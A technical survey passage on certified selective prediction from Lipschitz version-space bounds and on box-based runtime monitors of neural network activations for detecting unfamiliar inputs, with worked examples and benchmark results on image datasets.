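$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,d(x, x')$$

for every pair of inputs, where $d$ is a chosen measure of distance. The version space is the set of all functions that obey the limit and fit every labelled point. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) traces the idea of version spaces to work by Mitchell in 1977.

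### Deriving the bounds

Suppose input $x_i$ has the value $y_i$. Between $x_i$ and a new input $x$, a function in the version space can rise or fall by at most $L\,d(x, x_i)$, so $f(x)$ lies between $y_i - L\,d(x, x_i)$ and $y_i + L\,d(x, x_i)$. Every labelled point gives such a range, and $f(x)$ must lie in all of them. This leaves the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper ones:

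$$l(x) = \max_i \bigl(y_i - L\,d(x, x_i)\bigr), \qquad u(x) = \min_i \bigl(y_i + L\,d(x, x_i)\bigr).$$

Blum and Nguyen (2026), in *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, show that these bounds are exact, without the looseness that IBP adds. As functions of $x$, both $l$ and $u$ satisfy the Lipschitz limit and fit the labels, so they belong to the version space. Their weighted averages do too, and these take every value between $l$ and $u$.

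For example, suppose a function with Lipschitz limit $L = 1$ equals $+1$ at 0 and $-1$ at 3, and its sign gives the class.

| Input | Range from the label at 0 | Range from the label at 3 | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | [−3, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1.5 | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 10 | [−9, 11] | [−8, 6] | [−8, 6] |

At input 1, no function in the version space is negative. At input 1.5, both signs are possible, so the system abstains. The bounds have the same width at both inputs, so a flag for a classifier should depend on whether the bounds allow more than one class, not on width alone.

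If the nearest labelled point is a distance $\delta$ away and the labels span a range $R$, the width of the bounds lies between $2L\delta - R$ and $2L\delta$. The width therefore grows without limit as the input moves away from the data, whereas a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1.

### Answering only when every function agrees

Perfect selective classification gives an answer only when all the functions in the version space predict the same class. If the true function is in the version space, the answer is never wrong. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) reports El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 finding that no other strategy guaranteed to avoid errors answers more often. Where two functions in the version space disagree, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

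The strategy can be too cautious to be useful. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) points to a case in El-Yaniv and Wiener's work where the strategy never gives an answer. It also gives no answer at any unlabelled input if there is no limit on how fast the function can change.

### Agreement between classification heads

Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, applied the rule to image classifiers. The system has a fixed pool of unlabelled images, requests labels for a few of them, and must then classify each of the others or abstain. A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, turns each image into a vector of 512 features, which the method scales to length one. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their scaled vectors. The head, the last part of the classifier, turns a feature vector $z$ into a logit $f_c(z)$ for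 each class $c$.

The bounds apply to each class's margin,

$$M_c(z) = f_c(z) - \max_{k \ne c} f_k(z),$$

which is positive only if the head ranks class $c$ first. The version space contains every head whose margins change no faster than a limit $L_c$ and whose margin for the labelled class is at least $m_i$ at each labelled image $i$. The number $m_i$ can't be negative or exceed the trained head's own margin there. For any head in this set, the margin of class $c$ lies between

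$$\max_{i:\,y_i = c} \bigl(m_i - L_c \|z - z_i\|\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{i:\,y_i \ne c} \bigl(-m_i + L_c \|z - z_i\|\bigr).$$

The upper bound holds because a head that puts image $i$'s class ahead by $m_i$ puts every other class behind by at least $m_i$.

The system answers if the upper bounds rule out all classes but one, or if one class has a lower bound that is at least zero and exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. Khosravani proves that in both cases every head in the version space gives the same answer. The trained head is one of them, so the method can withhold its prediction but never changes it.

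The rules become simpler if all classes share one limit $L$ and the user adds no safety gap. A positive margin already means that every head ranks the class first, although the paper treats a positive lower bound as only partial evidence for the class. Apart from ties, the system therefore answers exactly when the new image lies within $m_i/L$ of some labelled image $i$, and it gives the new image that image's label. With $m_i = 6$ and $L = 10$, this distance is 0.6. This method draws its regions around the labelled examples, whereas robustness methods prove that the class is constant in a region around the new input.

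Khosravani also proves that adding the system's own answers as new labels leaves the version space unchanged, so learning from those answers doesn't let the system answer any more inputs.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The pools were the test sets of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images, and SVHN, with 26,032. The ResNet-18 had been trained on each dataset's separate training images. Khosravani compared three ways of choosing which images to label. The greedy method repeatedly picks the image with the most uncovered neighbours within a fixed distance. The k-centre method picks the image farthest from those already chosen, and the third picks at random. The table gives the highest coverage, meaning the share of the pool that the system answered.

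| Dataset and choice of images | 0.5% labelled | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greedy | 80.4% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51.5% | 69.2% | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, k-centre | 13.9% | 21.3% | 29.7% | 42.1% |
| SVHN, greedy | 77.9% | 72.1% | 68.2% | 60.8% |
| SVHN, random | 68.2% | 62.6% | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| SVHN, k-centre | 33.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

With only 50 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the greedy choice settled four fifths of the pool. The k-centre method did much worse, probably because it picks unusual images with few neighbours. On SVHN, greedy coverage fell as the number of labels rose. This was possible because Khosravani trained a new head for each set of labels, which changed the margins and limits. If these had been fixed, coverage could not have fallen, because extra labels can only shrink the version space.

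All four baselines used the same trained head. One set a threshold on softmax confidence, and another set a threshold on the gap between the top two logits. The third answered when a conformal prediction set contained a single class, and the fourth used a small extra model trained to decide when to abstain. On risk-coverage curves, the agreement rule was competitive with the threshold methods, and often better, up to the highest coverage it could reach. The threshold methods could reach higher coverage.

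### The choice of L

The bounds are guaranteed to contain the true value only if the true function satisfies the Lipschitz limit $L$ under the chosen distance. In the example with two labels, the function falls by 2 over a distance of 3, so $L$ must be at least 2/3. Any larger $L$ is also consistent with the labels.

| $L$ | Bounds at 1 | Bounds at 1.5 | Share of the range from 0 to 3 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
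| 2/3 | [0.33, 0.33] | [0, 0] | 100% |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 67% |
| 2 | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] | 33% |
| 10 | [−9, 11] | [−14, 14] | 7% |

At the smallest limit that fits the labels, the upper and lower bounds coincide everywhere between them. Suppose the true function stays at $+1$ up to 0.4, falls in a straight line to $-1$ at 0.6, and stays there. It fits both labels but needs $L = 10$. With $L = 1$, the bounds at 0.8 are $[0.2, 1.2]$, so the system answers "positive" although the true value is $-1$. Setting $L = 10$ makes the bounds correct, but the system then abstains on 93% of the range.

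Data can't confirm that an assumed $L$ is large enough, because the limit has to hold for every pair of possible inputs. Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that one can't estimate an upper bound on the limit without sampling every pair. A common estimate is the steepest slope between any two labelled points. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, prove that a version of this estimate, adjusted for noise, approaches the true limit as the data fill the input space, but an estimate from a finite sample isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. New labels can, however, show that an assumed $L$ is too small, as *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) notes.

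Ataei and colleagues bound a trained network's error using the input's distance from stored training points, assuming the Lipschitz limit $L$ is known. Their earlier method divided $L$ between the parts of the network by rules of thumb, and its bounds failed in up to 8.2% of cases. The newer method eliminated these failures, but its bounds can still fail if $L$ is set too low.

The distance measure matters as much as $L$, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that it can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between images as the largest difference in any pixel value. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual size of an attack. The paper therefore concluded that a classifier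 could be both accurate and robust.

The same distance is discouraging for bounds from labels. If the two classes have the values $+1$ and $-1$, $L$ must be at least $2/0.212 = 9.4$. A label then settles the class only for photographs that match the labelled one to within $1/9.4 = 0.106$ in every pixel. Few new photographs would, so the system would abstain on nearly all of them.

Khosravani avoids this by measuring distance between features and taking $L$ from the trained head. For a linear head, where $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$,

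$$L_c = \max_{k \ne c} \|w_c - w_k\|.$$

For deeper heads, the method computes standard bounds from the weights. The simplest bound multiplies the limits of the individual layers, and Brau and colleagues describe it as typically far too pessimistic. A larger $L$ shrinks the answered regions, so the system abstains more often.

This $L$ is a valid limit for the trained head, but it implies nothing about the true classes. The theorem guarantees that all heads in the version space agree, but they can all be wrong. Khosravani acknowledges that correctness needs further assumptions, such as classes that are well separated in feature space. Li and colleagues saw the features of dogs overlap with those of cats, a kind of failure that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse. If a dog's features are close enough to a labelled cat's, every head in the version space classifies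 it as a cat. Scaling the features to length one also keeps any two images' features within 2 of each other, so the bounds can't keep widening as an input becomes stranger.

### Wrong and noisy labels

Some wrong labels can be detected because they conflict with other labels under the Lipschitz limit. In the example with $L = 1$, suppose we add a wrong label of $-1$ at 0.5. No function that satisfies the limit can fall by 2 over a distance of 0.5, so the version space is empty. At 0.25, the lower bound of 0.75 is above the upper bound of $-0.75$. Crossed bounds show that a label is wrong or $L$ is too small, but not which. A wrong label at 10 would not conflict with the other labels, so the system would give wrong answers near it without any warning.

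Real datasets contain such contradictions. Yang and colleagues found an image that appears twice in SVHN with different labels, and no function with a finite $L$ can fit both.

For measurements with a known maximum error $e$, the usual remedy is to subtract $e$ from the lower bound and add it to the upper. With $e = 0.5$, the bounds at 1 become $[-0.5, 1.5]$. If $e$ is unknown, *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) finds the smallest value for which the bounds don't cross at the measured points, and increases it slightly for safety. Widening the bounds doesn't help with wrong class labels, because changing $+1$ to $-1$ is an error of 2, and bounds widened by 2 would contain both $+1$ and $-1$ even at the labelled points.

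Blum and Nguyen instead allow up to $b$ labels to be wrong by any amount. If the labels don't contradict each other, the lower bound is the $(b+1)$th highest of the individual lower limits, and the upper bound is the $(b+1)$th lowest of the individual upper limits. Allowing one wrong label in the original example widens the bounds at 1 from $[0, 1]$ to $[-3, 2]$.

If the labels do contradict each other, the possible values can form separate intervals. In Blum and Nguyen's example, $L$ is 1 and a new input is at distance 1 from two points labelled 10 and $-10$, and at distance 10 from a third labelled 0. The first two labels can't both be right. If only one label is wrong, the value lies in $[-10, -9]$ or $[9, 10]$. A single interval from $-10$ to 10 would wrongly include values near zero. For $n$ labels, their algorithm finds the exact set in time that grows as $n^2 + b^4$.

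*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar guarantee for classes. The learner reports each answer with a corruption limit, stated as a share of the training data. The answer is correct if an attacker has corrupted no more than that share and the true function belongs to the assumed set. If no function in the set fits even the clean data perfectly, the learner keeps every function with low error. It can then be wrong only where all of these functions are wrong.

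Khosravani's method doesn't account for wrong labels. Since $m_i$ can't be negative, the trained head must give every labelled image its stated class, or the guarantee doesn't apply. If the head fits a wrong label, nearby images get the same wrong class, along with a proof that all the heads agree on it. With 50 greedily chosen labels on CIFAR-10, the system gave answers for about 160 images per label, so one wrong label could affect many answers.

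## Boxes around a network's hidden activations

Khosravani's rule compares each new image with individual labelled images in a network's feature space. A box monitor instead stores only the lowest and highest values each hidden neuron took on the training data. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used these ranges to detect inputs from classes that a classifier had never learned. Classifiers often give such inputs high softmax confidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave a digit classifier 10,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, and it classified about 4,000 of them with confidence above 0.95.

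To build the monitor, Henzinger and colleagues run the trained network on its training inputs and record the values in a layer near the output. For each class, they keep only the inputs that the network classified correctly, divide the recorded values into clusters, and draw the smallest box around each cluster. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, however many inputs it summarises. When a new input arrives, the network predicts a class, and the monitor accepts the prediction if the layer's values lie in any of that class's boxes. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

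The clustering method is k-means, which groups points around a given number of centres. The algorithm adds clusters until one more would reduce the total squared distance to the centres by less than a chosen fraction $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ gives more and smaller boxes.

### A two-neuron example

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give a small example that shows why the clusters matter. The network has two inputs and two hidden neurons,

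$$h_1 = 0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2,$$

and predicts class 1 whenever $h_1$ is larger than $h_2$. It does so for all six of these training inputs, but two of them belong to class 2.

| Input | Hidden values | True class |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0.06) | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | (0.18, 0.16) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | (0.70, 0.60) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | (0.80, 0.70) | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.25) | (0.29, 0.28) | 2 |
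| (0.4, 0.35) | (0.39, 0.38) | 2 |

A single box around the hidden values of the four correct predictions is $[0.08, 0.80] \times [0.06, 0.70]$. The new input $(0.6, 0.5)$ has hidden values $(0.58, 0.56)$, which lie inside this box, so the monitor accepts the prediction of class 1. But no correctly classified training input produced values near these. The four points form two pairs, and a box around each pair gives $[0.08, 0.18] \times [0.06, 0.16]$ and $[0.70, 0.80] \times [0.60, 0.70]$. The new hidden values lie outside both, so a monitor that uses these two boxes raises an alarm. The small boxes cover only about 4% of the large one, and in the rest of it the single-box monitor accepts values unlike any it recorded.

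Like IBP, a box ignores how neurons vary together. The first small box contains $(0.08, 0.16)$, although $h_1$ was larger than $h_2$ for every input used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add limits on pairs of neurons. On MNIST, boxes in four layers detected more novel digits than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms. The boxes took 2 seconds and the octagons took 121.

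### Tests with held-out classes

Henzinger and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They trained each network on only some of a dataset's classes, ranging from the first two to all but the last. They built the monitor from the same images and tested both the network and the monitor on images from all the classes.

They compared the boxes with softmax confidence, using thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 adjusted for the number of known classes. Confidence did poorly when there were few known classes, but results at two thresholds can't show which score ranks inputs better.

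*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) provided another baseline, a monitor that stores the patterns of active and inactive neurons seen in each class and accepts new patterns that differ from a stored one in at most a few neurons. On MNIST, this monitor took 17 seconds to check 10,000 images using one layer, while the boxes took 2 seconds using four layers. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

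In some runs, Henzinger and colleagues enlarged the boxes to include the test images of the known classes. This was bound to remove the false alarms on those images, but in many cases it hardly changed the detection of novel images, because the larger boxes took in few more of them.

Enlarging every box by a fixed factor had a similar effect. With five known and five novel digits, 9% was the smallest enlargement that removed all false alarms. That figure comes from the test images, so a monitor using it would probably still raise some false alarms on new data. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to reach their full size, so Henzinger and colleagues used larger clusters there and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

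The best choice of layers to watch depended on how many classes the network was trained on. On MNIST, the last hidden layer was enough when training covered most of the digits. When it covered only a few, requiring the values in all of the last three hidden layers to lie inside their boxes worked better than watching any single layer. Watching more layers increased the number of alarms, and most of the extra alarms were correct.

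These experiments don't cleanly separate novelty from error, because they count an alarm as correct whenever the prediction is wrong, even on a familiar image. The CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies between 71% and 95% on the classes they were trained on. At 71%, a network trained on nine of the ten classes would make about 2,600 mistakes on familiar test images, while the test set would contain only 1,000 novel images.

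*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) reports less favourable results from a broader test. It compared three monitors, one of which used values inside the network, on 79 datasets that included noise, sensor failures, gradual shifts and attacks as well as new classes. None of the monitors was more accurate than one that raised alarms at random.

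In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested six monitors, including the box monitor, in 54 settings. Like Paplhám and colleagues, they concluded that results on OOD inputs do not show which monitor is best at finding errors. A box monitor can miss mistakes on familiar inputs. For example, if an ordinary photograph of a cat produces hidden values typical of a dog, those values lie inside the dog boxes and the monitor accepts the wrong label.

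### Boxes for wrong predictions

Wu and colleagues address this failure by also recording the hidden values of training inputs that the network misclassified. Each class gets one set of boxes for correct predictions and another for wrong ones. The monitor accepts a new prediction if the input's hidden values lie only in a box for correct predictions, returns "uncertain" if they lie in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else.

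In the two-neuron example, the box for wrong predictions of class 1 is $[0.29, 0.39] \times [0.28, 0.38]$. The new input $(0.35, 0.3)$ has hidden values $(0.34, 0.33)$, which lie both in this box and in the single large box for correct predictions. A monitor with that large box therefore returns "uncertain", where the original method would accept the input. With the two small boxes, the monitor rejects the input, as the original method would.

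An input outside the boxes for correct predictions already raises an alarm, so the boxes for wrong predictions can change a verdict only where they overlap the boxes for correct ones. If tighter clustering removes the overlap, the boxes for wrong predictions no longer affect any decision, although they can still show that a rejected input resembles past mistakes. If the overlap remains however small the clusters are, right and wrong predictions are mixed in that layer, and the designer may need a different layer or a better network.

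To measure how much empty space the clustering removes, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into a grid, with as many intervals along each side as there are points. The clustering coverage is the share of grid cells that the small boxes touch. With four points, the grid has 16 cells and the two small boxes touch one cell each, so the coverage is 2/16, or 12.5%. Coverage changes quickly only for intermediate values of $\tau$, so a designer has a narrower range to try.

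Their main experiment used an MNIST classifier with 99.24% accuracy and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images as novel inputs. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$. At most settings, the monitors raised very few false alarms but missed many novel images. Smaller clusters caught more novel images, and the monitors began to reject familiar images only at very small values of $\tau$, mostly below 0.1. The best $\tau$ differed between classes. The output layer worked best on MNIST, but when Fashion-MNIST was the familiar data, the fourth layer from the end usually did better.

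The "uncertain" verdicts usually disappeared at small values of $\tau$. Wu and colleagues warn that this can happen because some clusters contain a single point, so the box describes only one training image.

The experiment provides little evidence about finding mistakes on familiar images. The classifier got only 76 test digits wrong, while there were 10,000 images of clothing, so the results mostly reflect the clothing. The boxes of wrong predictions are also drawn from few examples, as they would be for any network that fits its training data almost perfectly. This one misclassified only about 144 of the 60,000 training images, or about 14 per class.

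### From an alarm to a score

A yes-or-no alarm treats an input just outside a box like one far away. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace it with a graded score, which they published in March 2026. Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the monitored values, and let $[L_{c,i}, U_{c,i}]$ be the interval for value $i$ in box $c$. For a class $k$ with boxes $C_k$, the score is the smallest number of values that lie outside a box:

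$$s(x, k) = \min_{c \in C_k} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[\phi_i(x) \notin [L_{c,i}, U_{c,i}]\bigr].$$

A variant adds up how far the values lie outside the box instead of counting them. The table shows both measures for the two small boxes from the example.

| Hidden values | Number outside | Total distance outside |
|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.19, 0.17) | 2 | 0.02 |
| (0.58, 0.56) | 2 | 0.16 |

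With only two neurons, a near miss and a distant one can get the same count. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of monitored values, so the count has many more levels.

The predicted class may be doubtful, so another version averages the scores of all the classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 10 and 30, the average is 18. The averaged score therefore reflects some of the information in softmax confidence.

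The method also monitors convolutional layers, where each channel applies the same filter at every position in an image. Recording the value at every position would make the boxes sensitive to small movements of an object. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead record each channel's lowest value, its highest value, and the share of positions where it is active. They cluster the images using only these shares, then draw the boxes using all the recorded values. They set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of training images in the class, which is about 70 for CIFAR-10.

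They tested the scores on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection, using networks that others had trained. "Far" inputs differ greatly from the familiar data, such as digits or textures for a CIFAR-10 network, while "near" inputs come from similar collections of photographs. The table gives AUROC, and the box scores use the count.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
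|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.902 | 0.711 |
| VIM | 0.935 | 0.887 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.927 | 0.721 |
| SCALE | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.965 | 0.814 |
| Boxes, predicted class | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.918 | 0.755 |
| Boxes, all classes | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.951 | 0.786 |

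VIM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, and SCALE rescales the network's internal values before computing a score. Boxes perform best on far inputs for both CIFAR datasets, with a large lead on CIFAR-100. On near inputs, they match nearest neighbours for CIFAR-10 and are no better than softmax confidence for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, SCALE leads on both near and far inputs. SCALE, from 2024, is the newest competitor, and its figures come from earlier publications. Its CIFAR-10 average for far inputs looks doubtful because it is lower than all three individual results listed beside it.

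Averaging over classes helped most on ImageNet, where a network's prediction among 1,000 classes is often uncertain. Near inputs were still hard to detect. A threshold that caught 95% of them would also flag 66% of familiar photographs, compared with 60% for SCALE.

The method's lead on near inputs was clearest with transformers. On two transformer networks trained on ImageNet, the averaged count scored 0.823 and 0.830, while the best competitors scored 0.801 and 0.790. VIM was still slightly better on far inputs.

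The experiments also show what each design choice contributed. On CIFAR-10, monitoring four convolutional layers as well as the last feature layer raised the AUROC on far inputs from 0.925 to 0.955. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered the AUROC on near inputs from 0.796 to 0.762, probably because early layers respond to edges and colours that all photographs share. The original monitor's k-means clustering did worse than a method that avoids elongated clusters. More clusters helped on CIFAR-10 but slightly hurt detection of near inputs on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images.

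Building the boxes for CIFAR-100 took a minute, most of it spent running the network on the training images. Scoring the whole test set added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network needed. Yahiaoui and colleagues measured only OOD detection, so their results don't show whether a high score also indicates a mistake on a familiar image.

### Observed values and possible values

A monitor's boxes enclose hidden values that the network produced on particular training inputs, whereas a reachable set contains every value it could produce from a region of inputs. If an input's hidden values lie outside an over-approximation of the reachable set, this proves that the input didn't come from the region. A value outside a monitor's box shows only that no training input assigned to that box produced it.

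An ordinary monitor is guaranteed only to accept the correctly classified inputs used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues add that alarms would always be justified if the boxes had converged, meaning that no further familiar input could enlarge them. No finite set of inputs can confirm convergence, because the next input might still fall outside the boxes.

Yet the reachable set of all valid inputs would be useless as a monitor. In the two-neuron example, if both inputs can be anything between 0 and 1, each hidden neuron can also take any value between 0 and 1, so boxes with these limits would never raise an alarm. An observed box can detect unfamiliar inputs because it leaves out values that are possible but did not occur in training.

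### Monitors built with propagated bounds

Observed boxes are prone to false alarms when conditions change slightly. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, met this problem with a vehicle on a laboratory race track, where small changes in the light during the day could set off the monitor. The remedy combines the two kinds of set. Cheng lets each training input vary by up to $\Delta$ in every coordinate, uses IBP to bound the resulting values in the monitored layer, and draws the box around these bounds instead of around the recorded values. If training input $x$ gives neuron $j$ the bounds $l_j(x)$ and $u_j(x)$, the box runs from

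$$L_j = \min_x l_j(x) \quad\text{to}\quad U_j = \max_x u_j(x).$$

In the two-neuron example, the input $(0.21, 0.11)$ differs from a training input by only 0.01 in each coordinate. Its hidden values are $(0.19, 0.17)$, just outside the first small box, so the ordinary monitor raises an alarm. With $\Delta = 0.02$, the propagated bounds enlarge that box to $[0.06, 0.20] \times [0.04, 0.18]$, and the input no longer triggers an alarm.

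Enlarging every box by a fixed percentage could also remove this alarm, but it doesn't account for how strongly each neuron responds to the input. When each input changes by at most 0.02, both neurons in the example also change by at most 0.02, but a neuron with weights of 3 and −3 could change by 0.12. Propagation would widen that neuron's interval accordingly. A percentage also can't widen the interval of a neuron that had the same value on every training input in a cluster, because that interval has zero width.

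The propagated boxes guarantee that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training input lies within $\Delta$ of the new input in every coordinate. However, an input far from all the training data can still land inside a box and raise no alarm.

Loose bounds make the boxes larger than necessary. The guarantee still holds, but the monitor misses some unfamiliar inputs, whereas loose bounds in a stability check cause unnecessary warnings. To limit this, the perturbation can start at a hidden layer instead of the input, so the bounds pass through fewer layers. The guarantee then covers small changes to that layer's values, not to the pixels. Propagation happens only while building the monitor, so checking a new input takes no extra time.

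Cheng tested the method on a network that steered the vehicle by predicting points along the track. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images. Propagated bounds reduced this to 0.125%, while the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. At ten images per second, the average time between false alarms would rise from about 16 seconds to 80, which is still short for a car on the road. Some monitors raised no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind. Cheng describes the evaluation as preliminary, and it covers a single laboratory setting.

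Cheng and colleagues also describe the reverse combination, in which a verifier takes an observed box as its input region and tries to prove that the remaining layers can't turn any values inside it into an unsafe output. In the two-neuron example, $h_2$ never exceeds $h_1$ in the box $[0.70, 0.80] \times [0.60, 0.70]$, so no values there can make the network prefer class 2. The same can't be proved for the other small box, because it contains $(0.08, 0.16)$, where $h_2$ is larger.

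Starting from a hidden layer makes verification much easier, since the verifier can skip the pixels and the early layers. The proof applies only when the hidden values are inside the box, so the monitor checks this for every input. An alarm means the proof does not cover the current output. But an object from an unknown class may produce values inside the box, and the network can then give it a wrong label that the proof permits without triggering an alarm.
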